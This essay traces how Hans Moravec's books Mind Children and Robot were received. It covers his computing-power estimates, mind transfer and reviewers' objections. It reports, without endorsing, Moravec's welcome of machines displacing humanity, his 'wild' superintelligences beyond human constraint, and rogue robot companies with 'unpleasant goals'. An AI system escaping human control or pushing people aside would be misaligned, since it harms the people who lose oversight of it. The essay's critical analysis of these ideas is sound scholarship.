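# How Hans Moravec's Mind Children (1988) and Robot (1999) Were Received

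## What the two books claimed

The roboticist Hans Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and wrote two books about the future of intelligent machines. Harvard University Press published *Mind Children* in October 1988, and German, Spanish, Japanese, French and Portuguese editions followed by 1992. Oxford University Press released *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* in late 1998, with a 1999 publication date. In both books Moravec argued that machines would match the human mind within about fifty years, that people could move their minds from their brains into computers, and that humanity should welcome the machines that would replace it. Responses from scientists, philosophers and reviewers ran from a referee's report in 1986 to a public debate about dangerous technologies in 2000.

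Moravec came to the subject through robot vision. In the 1970s he was finishing a thesis at the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory on a mobile robot that could see. Moravec (1998), in the preface to *Robot*, recalled that the laboratory's computer needed hours to match the views from two cameras, while human vision does vastly more every tenth of a second. His adviser John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory, held that existing computers were fast enough and lacked only the right programs. Moravec decided that they were about a million times too slow. He said so in 1978 in *Analog*, a science fiction magazine, and proposed a crash program that might produce a humanlike machine in ten years by wiring together millions of microprocessors. Nobody funded it, and he began redoing his estimates for a book.

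### The retina calculation

*Mind Children* starts from a view of evolution in which genes once held nearly all the information that shaped a living thing, but people now keep a vast and growing body of knowledge outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, Moravec wrote, that culture can carry on without human biology, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". Intelligent machines would then replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. He saw this succession as a continuation of human history, because the machines would be the children of human minds and would inherit what people had learned.

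None of this yields a date. For that Moravec compared the eye with a computer, and Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from the book, went through the sum. The retina is a sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eyeball, half a millimeter thick and less than a square centimeter in area. About 100 million light-detecting cells feed layers of other cells that average and compare their signals, and a million output cells send the results down the optic nerve. Each output cell reports on one patch of the image, signaling a spot, a line or a movement, about ten times a second. Researchers in computer vision had spent twenty years writing programs to detect the same features, and such programs need at least 100 instructions for each detection. A computer doing the retina's work must therefore carry out

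1,000,000 outputs × 10 results per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second.

That is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second, Moravec's usual unit), roughly the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer.

Moravec then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain, which has about 1,000 times as many neurons but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Scaling by neuron count would give one million MIPS, and scaling by volume would give 100 million. He chose a factor of 10,000, which he called a compromise, and arrived at 10 million MIPS, or 10 trillion instructions per second.

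Matching overall human mental performance, which Moravec called human equivalence, would take about a million times the power of a typical desk computer. He had plotted the cost of computing since the start of the century and found that it fell a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a personal computer would gain a millionfold and reach human equivalence in forty years, or around 2028. He wrote that a supercomputer would get there in "a little over twenty years", though at his own rate a 10,000-fold gain over the Cray 2 would take nearer twenty-seven if the price stayed the same. Some later readers have misread the earlier date. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) has an imaginary Moravec forecast human-level machine intelligence in about 2010. Moravec expected a supercomputer to have sufficient hardware by roughly that date, but he expected robots to acquire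 humanlike intellectual abilities from about 2030.

In the third chapter of *Robot*, Moravec (1998) kept his retina figure of 1,000 MIPS but changed the multiplier. He scaled by volume alone, which gave 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, ten times his earlier estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled this as a switch from neuron count to volume, but neuron count alone would have given a tenth of the figure he published in the 1980s.

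| | *Mind Children* | *Robot* |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | 1,000 MIPS | 1,000 MIPS |
| Multiplier from retina to brain | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Whole brain | 10 million MIPS | 100 million MIPS |
| Price of a computer with that power | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Years until humanlike performance | 40 | 40 |

In the preface to *Robot*, Moravec called the tenfold increase "a slight rise in the estimated difficulty". He could call it slight because computers were improving faster than before. Their power had doubled every two years until the 1970s and every eighteen months in the 1980s, and was now doubling every year. Still, a forty-year forecast made in 1998 ends ten years later than one made in 1988. Moravec's dates also refer to different milestones. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, expected cheap enough hardware in the 2020s, but he placed the humanlike robot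 around 2040.

In that paper he also tested the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about one thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could bring about one thirtieth of his brainpower to bear on chess, in which case the numbers agree. But he had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so the agreement is weak evidence. (He drew further support from an estimate of the brain's memory.)

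Moravec himself pointed out a more serious difficulty. If 100 million MIPS do the work of 100 billion neurons, each neuron gets 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Vision researchers had written such programs for the retina. The estimate holds only if someone can write equally efficient ones for the rest of the brain, which is far less well understood.

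Moravec thought that intelligent machines would need suitable software as well as fast hardware. *After Life* reviewed two established ways of writing that software. Artificial neural networks, which imitate nervous tissue, could at the time manage only simple, slug-like learning. Reasoning programs could match trained people at narrow tasks but had no common sense. For example, a medical program given a description of a broken car would probably prescribe an antibiotic. Moravec put his hopes in robotics, where engineers would add abilities to machines in roughly the order animals had evolved them.

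Moravec again attributed past failure in artificial intelligence to hardware. In his online preview of the same chapter, Moravec (1998) argued that from 1960 to 1990 researchers had worked with about 1 MIPS, the power of an insect's nervous system, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper. Once they had more than 100 MIPS, in the 1990s, machines began reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country. McCarthy had a different diagnosis. Moravec remembered him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", whose arrival can't be predicted from falling computer prices.

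### The robot surgeon and pattern identity

Moravec did not want to spend a long life listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk, so he looked for a way to join them. He argued that genetic engineering would not be enough, because an improved human would still be made of protein, which breaks down outside a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and would still think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second. Transplanting the brain into a robot body would leave the person with the same slow neurons. The remaining option was mind transfer, moving a person's mind from brain to computer, which reviewers at the time usually called "downloading" or "uploading". His description of how it might work became the best-known passage in the book.

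The patient lies awake in an operating room, beside a computer that lacks only a program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimeters of tissue and detect the pulses passing among its neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, gives it the same inputs as the tissue, and adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the living tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button repeatedly, and should feel no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the idle cells and starts on the next layer. In the end the skull is empty, yet the patient has never lost consciousness or a train of thought.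 The surgeon lifts out the hand, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient opens new eyes in a body "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

That button shows that the program sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, and Moravec assumed that such a program also continues the patient's experience. Two philosophical positions would support him. Functionalism is the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, whatever material does it. Strong AI is the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose rejected strong AI when he reviewed the book in 1990, and several philosophers later attacked *Robot* on similar grounds.

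The procedure in the passage would also need more computing power than the retina calculation allows for. *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes an earlier version in which the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons, much smaller than the thousand-neuron groups Moravec used to estimate the brain's computing power. He added that the surgeon could merge several clumps into a single, more efficient program. Even so, a computer that matches human performance might not be able to run a copy of a particular human, so Moravec's date for the first kind of computer does not establish when such copies would be possible.

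Gradual replacement was one of several methods. In the 1986 essay Moravec also imagined scanning the whole brain at once and building a new person from the scan. Another method was a portable computer that observed its owner for a lifetime until it could take over as a perfect mimic. He anticipated the objection that the copy is an impostor and that, if the copying destroys the original, the original has died. He called the assumption behind this objection *body identity*, which holds that a person is the particular stuff of a particular body. He proposed *pattern identity* instead, which holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. On this view, the person continues if the process does, and "the rest is mere jelly".

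Moravec illustrated the difference between the two positions with a matter transmitter, a science fiction device that scans a traveler atom by atom, takes the body apart, and sends instructions for building a duplicate elsewhere from local atoms. The machine kills the traveler if body identity is correct, but the traveler survives if pattern identity is correct. Moravec held that if two receivers picked up the signal and two travelers stepped out, both would be the original person, though most people feel that at least one must be a copy. He compared a person to the sentence "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books print it.

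Two copies of a person start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. Moravec held that destroying one at the instant of arrival kills nobody, since the other has the same thoughts and the same possible future. If both live for a year, however, killing one is the murder of a unique human being. He admitted that the point at which two copies become two people is about as hard to fix as the point at which a fetus becomes a person.

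A reader can accept that a patient survives Moravec's surgical operation and still deny that a person survives the transmitter. The operation has no moment at which the patient obviously stops existing, and it leaves only one person at the end, so it may persuade someone who thinks survival requires continuity. The cases of a backup tape and a second receiver lack this reassurance and depend entirely on pattern identity. Moravec supported pattern identity mainly by comparing a person to a message, claiming that it is "most useful" to count many printed copies as one message. His opponents dispute whether people can be counted the same way.

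Moravec expected mind transfer to preserve the individual only for a while. A transferred person could turn up a control to think a thousand times faster, keep copies in safe places, travel between planets by laser beam, and edit out boredom. Minds could also exchange memories, and since other people would always have better skills to offer, Moravec expected that "in the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences". Identity would dissolve into a shared pool, which would grow into a civilization spreading out from the sun and turning lifeless matter into mind. In the 1986 essay he concluded that it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry on our heritage alone or together with transcriptions of ourselves. Mind transfer would thus let a person take part in the succession but would not prevent it. In *Mind Children* he predicted that a "tide of cultural change" would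 sweep humanity away and leave its machines in its place.

### What *Robot* added

In *Robot*, Moravec forecast four generations of "universal robot", a machine that would be to physical work what a universal computer is to information, with ten years for each generation. The first, due by 2010, would have a lizard's grasp of space, the second a mouse's ability to learn, the third a monkey's imagination, and the fourth, due by about 2040, human reasoning. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), an essay whose title and much of whose text he reused in the book, explains how the generations would differ. If a corner of the kitchen is too cramped for a first-generation robot to finish a job, it stays stuck until its owner changes the kitchen or the software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and finds its own way round. A third-generation robot rehearses the job in an internal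 simulation and makes its mistakes there. A fourth-generation robot can take an instruction as broad as "earn a living" and write its own program for carrying it out.

Moravec admitted in the preface to *Robot* that one forecast in *Mind Children* had already failed. He had expected the small companies then selling cleaning and security robots to move on to better models, but customers did not want the first ones and the companies folded. He thought his new schedule was probably "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

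He also tried to work out how people would live once robots did all the work. Companies run by machines would make goods cheaply, but people without wages could not buy them. He proposed taxing the companies to pay everyone a pension, and lowering the retirement age by stages until it reached birth. Only humans would vote. They would write the law into the companies' controlling software, as an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's three laws for fictional robots, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that went wrong. Moravec accepted that accident or malice could still produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". He expected even obedient companies to understand their customers so well that they would steer them as adults steer toddlers.

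Moravec wrote that people who wanted to become machines would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth. He called these emigrants "Exes", along with the robot companies that were no longer under human control. Jim Fehlinger's mailing-list message *Re: Disquieting transhumanism* (2001) quotes his harsh account of their life in space, with page numbers. Exes that fell behind their neighbors would probably be "eaten", their matter and useful thoughts used by others, and the same might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late. The protected life on Earth would not last either, because sooner or later something from space "will come back to bite". Moravec himself described these dangers, though some reviewers did not mention any.

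*Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis Moravec posted for readers, distinguished "tame" superintelligences, which people might persuade to look after them for a while, from "wild" ones beyond human constraint, to which the future would belong. Robots would displace people from essential work, he wrote, and "rather quickly, they could displace us from existence". He was "not as alarmed as many" by this possibility because he regarded the machines as humanity's offspring. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once they had nothing more to contribute themselves.

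### Five kinds of objection

Critics could break into this argument at several places, and their complaints sort into five kinds.

- Feasibility: a machine cannot have a mind, or mind transfer cannot work, however long engineers keep at it.
- Timing: such machines may come, but not on Moravec's schedule. A critic might dispute the scaling from retina to brain, the growth of computing power, or the assumption that software will keep up.
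- Survival of the person as a pattern: the program in the computer may think and feel, and still be somebody else. This is a denial of pattern identity.
- Desirability: succession would be bad even if it went just as Moravec described.
- Danger: the machines might harm people or escape control against people's wishes.

It is easy to confuse the objection that a future is undesirable with the objection that it is dangerous. The Futurist (1999) reported Moravec's suggestion in *Robot* that robots may surpass humans so far that we end up like pets or animals in a nature preserve. A reader who thinks a pet's life is degrading for a human, however kind the owner, finds this future undesirable, while one who worries that the owner may stop feeding the pet finds it dangerous. Human extinction can raise either objection. If people step aside willingly, as Moravec hoped, the objection must be that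 something valuable would be lost. If the machines push them aside, the objection is also about danger.

### Which reviews survive

Moravec kept lists of reviews on his university web pages. *Book Reviews of Mind Children* has three entries, from the *Washington Post* in October 1988 and the *New York Times* and the *New Yorker* in January 1989. *Book Reviews of ROBOT* has eighteen, running from *Lingua Franca* in the fall of 1998 to *SIAM News*, a newspaper for applied mathematicians, in May 2000. The others include *Nature*, *Wired*, several daily newspapers, the book trade's advance notices and two science fiction magazines. The counts are a poor measure of how much attention each book attracted, because the web hardly existed when the first came out and old newspaper notices were easier to lose.

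Moravec's own lists of reviews are selective and leave out some of the harshest criticism, including Penrose's review in The New York Review of Books. The lists lean in his favor, although he did not simply suppress disagreement. Beside the *New York Times* review of *Robot*, he posted his own letter to the newspaper's editor. The lists also omit friendly notices. Kirkus Reviews (1988), whose reviewer called Moravec "a highly knowledgeable and creative talent", is absent from the list for *Mind Children*. The oldest surviving response, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), was never meant for print. McCarthy wrote this report on the manuscript two years before the book was published, and it remains among his computer files from Stanford.

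## The first readers of Mind Children, 1986 to 1989

John McCarthy disagreed with Moravec about what artificial intelligence lacked, but he advised Harvard University Press to publish the book, mainly because it had a large number of ideas that he thought many readers would find interesting. *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a file dated December 31, 1986, contains his letter to Howard Boyer at the press and a set of rougher notes. McCarthy found some of the ideas convincing and others not, without saying which, and he expected most readers to react the same way.

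McCarthy then made nine criticisms, mostly of the writing. He found the history of computing dull, wanted fuller references, and noticed that Moravec repeated parts of his autobiography in two chapters. He liked the material on skyhooks, cables hanging from orbit that could lift cargo into space, but saw little connection to the rest of the book.

A more serious criticism was about candor. Moravec had described ways of building "nanocomputers", whose working parts would be about the size of molecules. McCarthy wrote that many of these ideas involved wishful thinking, which Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge. In his notes, McCarthy applied the remark to the whole book, which "should be more frank about its wishful thinking". Penrose complained in 1990 that Moravec mixed fact with speculation, but McCarthy did not object to the speculation as long as Moravec admitted to it.

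McCarthy's doubt about nanocomputers is a mild objection to Moravec's timing, since Moravec needed new kinds of hardware to keep computing power growing for forty years. McCarthy did not reject the growth curve, and called the extrapolations "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He was best placed to object that the field lacked ideas rather than speed, as he had told Moravec years before, but he left this out. If he was right, even an accurate forecast of computing power would not give a date for human equivalence.

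McCarthy suggested that Moravec expand the chapter "What am I?", on personal identity, but he did not say whether he accepted pattern identity. Neither the letter nor the notes mention danger, and McCarthy did not discuss whether succession would be good. A publisher's referee has to judge whether a book should be published, so these omissions are weak evidence of what he thought.

McCarthy also corrected details, with mixed success. Moravec had made real errors on a page about computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. He had written that multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes a number of steps proportional to *n*³. This is true of the schoolbook method, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer needs *n* multiplications. McCarthy pointed out that two 2-by-2 matrices can be multiplied with seven multiplications rather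 than eight. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat them as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and do the same inside each block, which reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. Moravec had also treated all problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, as convertible into one another. McCarthy replied that this holds only for the hardest of them, the NP-complete problems.

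McCarthy misremembered other points himself. He thought engineers had built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, but they built it at the University of Pennsylvania and moved it to Aberdeen afterward. He wanted Moravec to credit the science fiction story "Waldo" with the idea of a force-amplifying hand, and guessed that its author, Robert Heinlein, was "Waldo somebody". McCarthy told Boyer that Moravec's mistakes about complexity did not affect his main points but would irritate people.

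### Whether the robots would take over

The earliest press reviewers gave opposite accounts of the book's main prediction. Kirkus Reviews, which covers books before publication, reviewed it on September 15, 1988. The reviewer contrasted Moravec's plan to build robots from the bottom up, adding senses and movement as evolution did, with attempts to imitate human reasoning directly. The result, the reviewer wrote, would probably be "fancy robots", but "the robots won't take over". Moravec had opted for symbiosis instead. People would send robot proxies to distant places, wear computer glasses that mapped their surroundings so that they never got lost, and gain "some sort of immortality" through robotic copies of their minds.

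All of those devices are in *Mind Children*, but the summary is wrong about succession, which Moravec plainly predicted. The reviewer may have drawn on the publisher's publicity. The last sentence of the publisher's description, as printed with the 1990 edition, begins "Rather than warning us of takeover by robots" and promises a wonderful future in which human minds might take part. Moravec was not warning anyone, because he welcomed the takeover he expected, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the lack of a warning for a prediction that no takeover would happen. Kirkus's reviewer raised none of the five objections, and dismissed the need for ten trillion operations a second as no problem for Moravec.

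Five weeks later, Noel Perrin (1988) wrote in *The Washington Post*, in a piece titled *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, that Moravec expected robots to take over "first Earth and then the universe". Perrin, who taught at Dartmouth College and had written on the human effects of robots for an encyclopedia of robotics, guessed that *Mind Children* was "the most lurid book ever published by Harvard University Press". Lingua Franca, a magazine about academic life, was still quoting the phrase ten years later.

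Perrin reduced the book to five claims. Within fifty years robots would do everything humans do, and do it better. They would then do things humans cannot. They would take over. Only sentimental fools would resist, because the robots would be plainly superior. Resistance would fail anyway, since even a genetically engineered superhuman would be, in Moravec's words, "just a second-rate kind of robot".

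The last two claims are independent. Someone who believes that nobody can stop succession may still think it a disaster, and someone who would welcome it may think that governments could easily prevent it. Moravec passed quickly from one claim to the other, and Perrin did not challenge him on either. Perrin also used more violent language than Moravec did. The passage he quoted in support of the takeover describes a family growing apart rather than a conquest, with robots leaving to seek their fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away".

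Perrin admitted that it would be easy to dismiss Moravec as "yet another mad scientist", and he thought the prose too technical and meandering for a lay audience. To show why readers should hesitate to dismiss him, Perrin cited *Inside the Robot Kingdom*, Frederik Schodt's sober account of robots at work in Japan. Schodt was a business journalist who spoke Japanese. A manager at the robot maker Fanuc told him that the company used to keep somebody on the premises at night but now let the plant run "by itself, unmanned". The Kajima Corporation had built a concrete-finishing robot that could do the work of three plasterers, and more accurately. In semiconductor factories, people caused contamination by shedding hair, skin and moisture. Perrin noted that Schodt had no interest in robots ruling the universe, yet supported the claim that robots were "gaining fast on every human ability".

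Schodt's examples support a narrower claim. Japanese factories in 1988 were good evidence that robots would displace people from some kinds of work, but little evidence of when a robot might match a person in general. Engineers design a factory around its machines, so that parts arrive in set positions and little else moves. Moravec had spent years on the much harder problem of getting a robot across an ordinary room. The small companies that sold cleaning and security robots for ordinary buildings later folded.

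Perrin partly conceded this, calling it "a far cry" from a supervised robot plasterer to robots that ruled the universe. He then relied on Moravec's figures. Computers had become a million times more powerful in forty years while people had stayed the same, and after the next millionfold increase "skepticism may come a little harder". This repeats the hardware argument, and Perrin did not ask whether the software would keep pace. He anticipated doubts about feasibility and timing and tried to weaken them, but he raised no objection of his own under any of the five headings.

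He also left out mind transfer, Moravec's proposed way for people to join the machines, so *Post* readers learned of the takeover without it. Kirkus told its readers that they might live on in machines and that no takeover was coming. Neither review showed how the two ideas fit together in the book.

### Pain without the quotation marks

Two longer reviews appeared in January 1989. *The New York Times* published "The Souls of the New Machines" on New Year's Day, by M. Mitchell Waldrop, a reporter for *Science* who had written a book on artificial intelligence. Tony, a blogger who read *Mind Children* after seeing it mentioned in a newspaper column, reprinted Waldrop's text in *Hans Moravec's Book*, a post on a City University of New York blog. Brad Leithauser's *No Loyalty to DNA* (1989) filled five pages of *The New Yorker* on January 9. Leithauser, a poet and novelist, took the title from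 a remark Moravec had once made about himself.

Both men enjoyed the book. Waldrop thought the early chapters on sensors, grippers and mechanical legs were worth the price by themselves. Leithauser called it a "tonic book" and was struck by Moravec's account of why seeing and walking are so hard for machines that can already prove theorems. Moravec argued that perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, and that conscious reasoning is only a thin layer on top. It is easier to teach a robot to play expert chess than to move the pieces. Writers now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

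Those pages left Leithauser feeling that the goal of a truly autonomous robot was "almost insurmountable." He concluded that someone so sober about the difficulties deserved a respectful hearing for even his most outlandish predictions. This is generous to Moravec. His honesty about the obstacles is a reason to trust his account of them, but if they are nearly insurmountable, they also make a forty-year schedule less plausible. Neither Leithauser nor Waldrop raised this objection, and Waldrop reported the forecast without disputing it.

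They shared the complaint that Moravec assumed, rather than argued, that machines could have minds. Leithauser found this assumption in a passage on training a robot. Moravec proposed software that would receive success messages, which he called "pleasure", and danger messages, which he called "pain", from anywhere in the machine. A pain message would tend to interrupt what the robot was doing, and a pleasure message would make it more likely to continue. Soon afterward he dropped the quotation marks. He wrote that if a large, dangerous robot had a detector that sent a pain signal when humans were near, the robot would become "shy of human beings" and so less likely to injure anyone.

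Leithauser objected that Moravec was now using *pain* as if it meant the same thing in a robot and in a person. The robot would avoid people whether or not its signals hurt, so the engineering works either way. But Moravec also wanted readers to accept robots as their children, and whether robots feel anything matters a great deal to that.

Moravec's messages interrupt a task, but human pain also seizes attention, spoils a person's mood, leaves memories and makes people beg for it to stop. A functionalist, who thinks pain is whatever plays the role of pain, could defend the change of wording by saying that the messages play that role. But because they play only a small part of it, a functionalist could also deny that they are pain and still accept that a more elaborate machine could suffer. Moravec would have needed to say how much of the role a signal must play to count as pain.

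Leithauser described the missing debate as being about whether any human activity is permanently inaccessible to machines. That is slightly different from whether machines can feel, since a machine might do everything a person does and feel nothing, even when it processes pain messages. Waldrop was more exact, writing that Moravec's whole thesis presumed that advanced robots would be conscious in the sense that people are, since "otherwise, how could they become our heirs?" Moravec did little to justify this assumption beyond saying that consciousness would be "emergent" in complex systems.

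Neither reviewer raised a feasibility objection of his own. Waldrop said he believed thought to be a very complex form of information processing. Leithauser thought Moravec might well be right and that most experts would probably agree with him, but called it unwise to pass over such an important controversy, which is a fair criticism of the book. He referred readers to *The Artificial Intelligence Debate*, a new collection edited by Stephen Graubard, for the skepticism, anger and foreboding missing from Moravec's book.

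Leithauser was then swayed himself by Moravec's speculation about machines with 10³⁰ times the power of a human mind. He wondered how anyone could deny that such machines would have "a rich and ranging inner life", even if they could never duplicate a human mind. But the machines' greater power does not support this conclusion, because if computation alone cannot produce experience, more of it cannot either, and if it can, a far smaller machine might be enough.

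### Work, dignity and war

Waldrop opened his review with a theory about the origin of life. Some scientists think clay crystals in the streams and oceans of the early Earth gave carbon-based molecules a surface on which to gather and link up. Once the molecules could reproduce by themselves, they no longer needed the clay. He asked whether humans might now be the clay for a new kind of life, and said Moravec's answer was "a resounding yes".

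Waldrop found much of this fun. As an example he described Moravec's robot bush, a rod about a yard long that splits into two arms, then four fingers, then eight smaller fingers, and so on down to about a trillion microscopic appendages. It could reach into a living organism, feel the positions of millions of parts at once and repair them almost instantly. But Waldrop pointed out that science fiction is fun too, and that Moravec wanted readers to take his book as a realistic sketch of the near future. They could therefore expect him to say whether that future was desirable.

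Waldrop thought Moravec faltered here. Moravec had said very little about how humanlike robots would affect employment or "humankind's sense of purpose and dignity", which Waldrop thought mattered more. Moravec never doubted that people would build whatever they could, because he expected economic competition to force every nation to develop robots as fast as possible. People would apparently just fade away. Waldrop concluded that without a more sensitive discussion, the book came close to "uncritical gee-whiz".

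This objection concerns whether Moravec's future is desirable, and it is stronger than Waldrop allowed. He granted that Moravec might be right that such doubts would make no difference in the long run. But an argument from competition shows at most that no country can safely hold back alone. It does not rule out an agreement among countries to hold back together, or address how people would live during the decades before the machines took over. The pension that Moravec later proposed in *Robot* would replace people's wages, but it does not settle what they would do with themselves or why they would still matter.

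However, Waldrop never mentioned mind transfer, and so judged the future Moravec described without its main consolation. Moravec would have replied to the charge that people would simply fade away by saying that they could go with the machines if they wished. A critic might reject this offer because the computer would contain somebody else, or because people who accepted it would soon lose their identities in a shared pool of memories.

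Waldrop also noted that Moravec had written little about war. He pointed out that military needs had always been among the main drivers of research on computers and robots, and that the first near-human machines might well be "robot soldiers and robot fighter planes". He did not suggest that these would disobey orders, so presumably they would kill the people their owners told them to kill. That still counts as a danger objection, because the victims would be harmed against their wishes, but Waldrop gave it only one sentence. Leithauser did not develop a danger objection either. He remarked that critics often compare scientists to Victor Frankenstein, whose creature turns on him, but said that Moravec reminded him more of a different novel.

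### Whether a deathless human is still human

In that novel, *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Jekyll believes that his good and bad sides torment each other and that life would be bearable if each had its own body. Leithauser found a similar idea in Moravec's prologue, which describes people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture" and imagines human thought freed from the mortal body. In Stevenson's story, the separation destroys Jekyll. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that people may need the half they would like to be rid of, and Leithauser went on to offer an argument.

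Leithauser wrote that Moravec does not take seriously enough the idea that "a deathless human being is not a human being at all". People know they will die, he reasoned, and this knowledge shapes their hopes, plans and art. A person who had moved into a computer, with copies stored in several places, would not expect to die. Such a life might be so different that nobody could recognize it as human. If everybody moved into computers, humanity would come to an end without anyone having died. On the day man makes himself immortal, Leithauser wrote, perhaps "he makes himself extinct". The poet Swinburne had observed that individual men are mortal while mankind is not, and Leithauser said that Moravec's future would reverse this.

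A reader can agree with Moravec that the patient wakes up in the new body as the same person and still hold that this person is no longer human. The objection is therefore to the desirability of mind transfer, not its possibility, and pattern identity does not answer it.

The argument has weaknesses, though. Many people have believed that they would live forever in another world, and nobody thinks this made them less human. Leithauser could reply that they still had to face the death of the body and could not be certain of what came after. Elsewhere in the review, he wrote of humans' shared "uncertainty and helplessness in the face of death", and believers experience both. Small children are a harder case, because they are human before they know anything about death. Perhaps they count as human because they grow up among people who do know. In that case the argument concerns a whole culture,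 and one immortal among mortals could still be human.

Length of life also comes in degrees. Leithauser quoted the biblical phrase "threescore years and ten" for the span that has framed human hopes. A person who lived to 140 would surely be human, and it is hard to see why someone who lived to 700 would not be. If a life without limit is inhuman, it ought to differ in some way from a life with a very distant death, but he did not say how. He might answer that a life can become less human gradually, but then it would be wrong to speak of extinction on a particular day.

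Moravec did not promise that nobody would ever die. Backup copies make accidental death less likely, and Leithauser himself wrote only that they would "virtually insure our immortality". A better reason for Leithauser's conclusion is the shared pool of memories that Moravec expected transferred people to form. If separate lives merge into one pool, humanity as a collection of individuals has ended, however long the memories last. Leithauser quoted Moravec's vision of a "supercivilization" made from all the life in the solar system and connected it with religious ideas about the oneness of life, but he did not use it to support this conclusion.

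Moravec expected human beings to disappear and did not think this was bad, so Leithauser had to show that something valuable would disappear with them. He used art as his example. Leithauser thought people can still connect with *Gilgamesh* and *Hamlet*, despite the distance in time and place, because they share a fear of death with the people who made them. He expected immortals to make extraordinary art of their own, in effect in a new language, but thought much of what people now revere "would suffer in translation".

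Leithauser's argument is modest and quite plausible. Readers do enjoy works from cultures whose beliefs about death they do not share, and the first people to transfer would remember having been mortal. But their descendants, who might never have had bodies, would have no such memory. Hamlet's fear of what comes after death might interest them as a historical curiosity. Leithauser identified a loss that Moravec did not consider, but he introduced the whole argument with "It may be" and gave no evidence that the loss would outweigh what immortals gained.

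### What Leithauser accepted

Leithauser was much less critical about whether the person survives. He retold the robot surgeon passage at length and compared its button to a device in an audio shop that lets a customer switch between two components without interrupting the music. The comparison makes the operation easy to picture, but the customer in the shop stays the same while the equipment changes, whereas the surgeon is gradually replacing the patient. When the patient tests the first layer, nearly all of the original brain is there to notice a difference. By the last layer, almost none of it is left, and the patient's report that everything feels the same comes from the program.

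He also described a slower method of mind transfer. A surgeon would install a microscopic monitor in the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain, and link it to a computer. At first the computer would only observe the signals and build a model of the person's thinking. Then it would begin to insert messages, which the person would experience as new knowledge and skills. The computer would take over functions as the aging brain lost them, and when the brain died the mind would already be in the machine. Leithauser called this method "seemingly less traumatic". It also makes the question of who survives harder to answer, since the person would have been absorbing the computer's contributions for years.

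Moravec wanted to extend the process to other animals. He thought machines could also take up the thoughts and motivations of those with large brains, such as dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid. For creatures with little or no nervous system, the machines might keep only the information in their DNA. Leithauser thought conventional religious debate would have little relevance to such a future. If Moravec was wrong about duplicating minds, his projections were, in his view, "pipe dreams" with no bearing on religion. If Moravec was right, traditional religions would either disappear or change completely, because an immortal creature would have no use for Heaven or Hell. Leithauser worried more about the psychological effects. Most people feel that human beings are special, and he thought they would give up this conviction slowly and painfully.

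The last of Moravec's ideas in the review was a way to bring back the dead. He imagined a simulator made of the superdense matter of a neutron star that could model the whole surface of the Earth atom by atom. It could run time backward and forward, making different random choices at important points to produce different plausible histories. According to pattern identity, the people in these histories would be as real as anyone alive, and the operators could bring them out into robot bodies. Leithauser ended by wondering about "the human cost" of never losing anything. He did not ask whether the people brought out would be the ones who had died. The simulator would produce many plausible pasts, with slightly different versions of each person, and no one could use pattern identity to pick out the right version without an independent record of the original pattern.

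Leithauser still found something poignant in the subject. He drew on *The Tomorrow Makers*, the journalist Grant Fjermedal's book about months spent among researchers in the United States and Japan. Some of them thought they had been born slightly too early. One told Fjermedal that everyone would like to be immortal and that the time was close, but that he was afraid of being in "the last generation to die". Leithauser did not draw this conclusion, but a researcher with that fear has a personal reason to hope for an early date, which may influence forecasts from the field.

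### The specialist reviews

Three more reviews appeared in specialist publications in 1989, but their texts are not freely available online, so any objections they raised are not covered here. Valerie Owen, managing director of a British management consultancy, reviewed the book for the engineering journal *Robotica*. Terrence Erdt (1989) gave it four pages in the August issue of *Computers and the Humanities*. He was the journal's associate editor and taught at Villanova University, according to a note on another of his book reviews in the same volume. Tom Easton (1989) reviewed it for *Analog*, the magazine in which Moravec had proposed his crash program.

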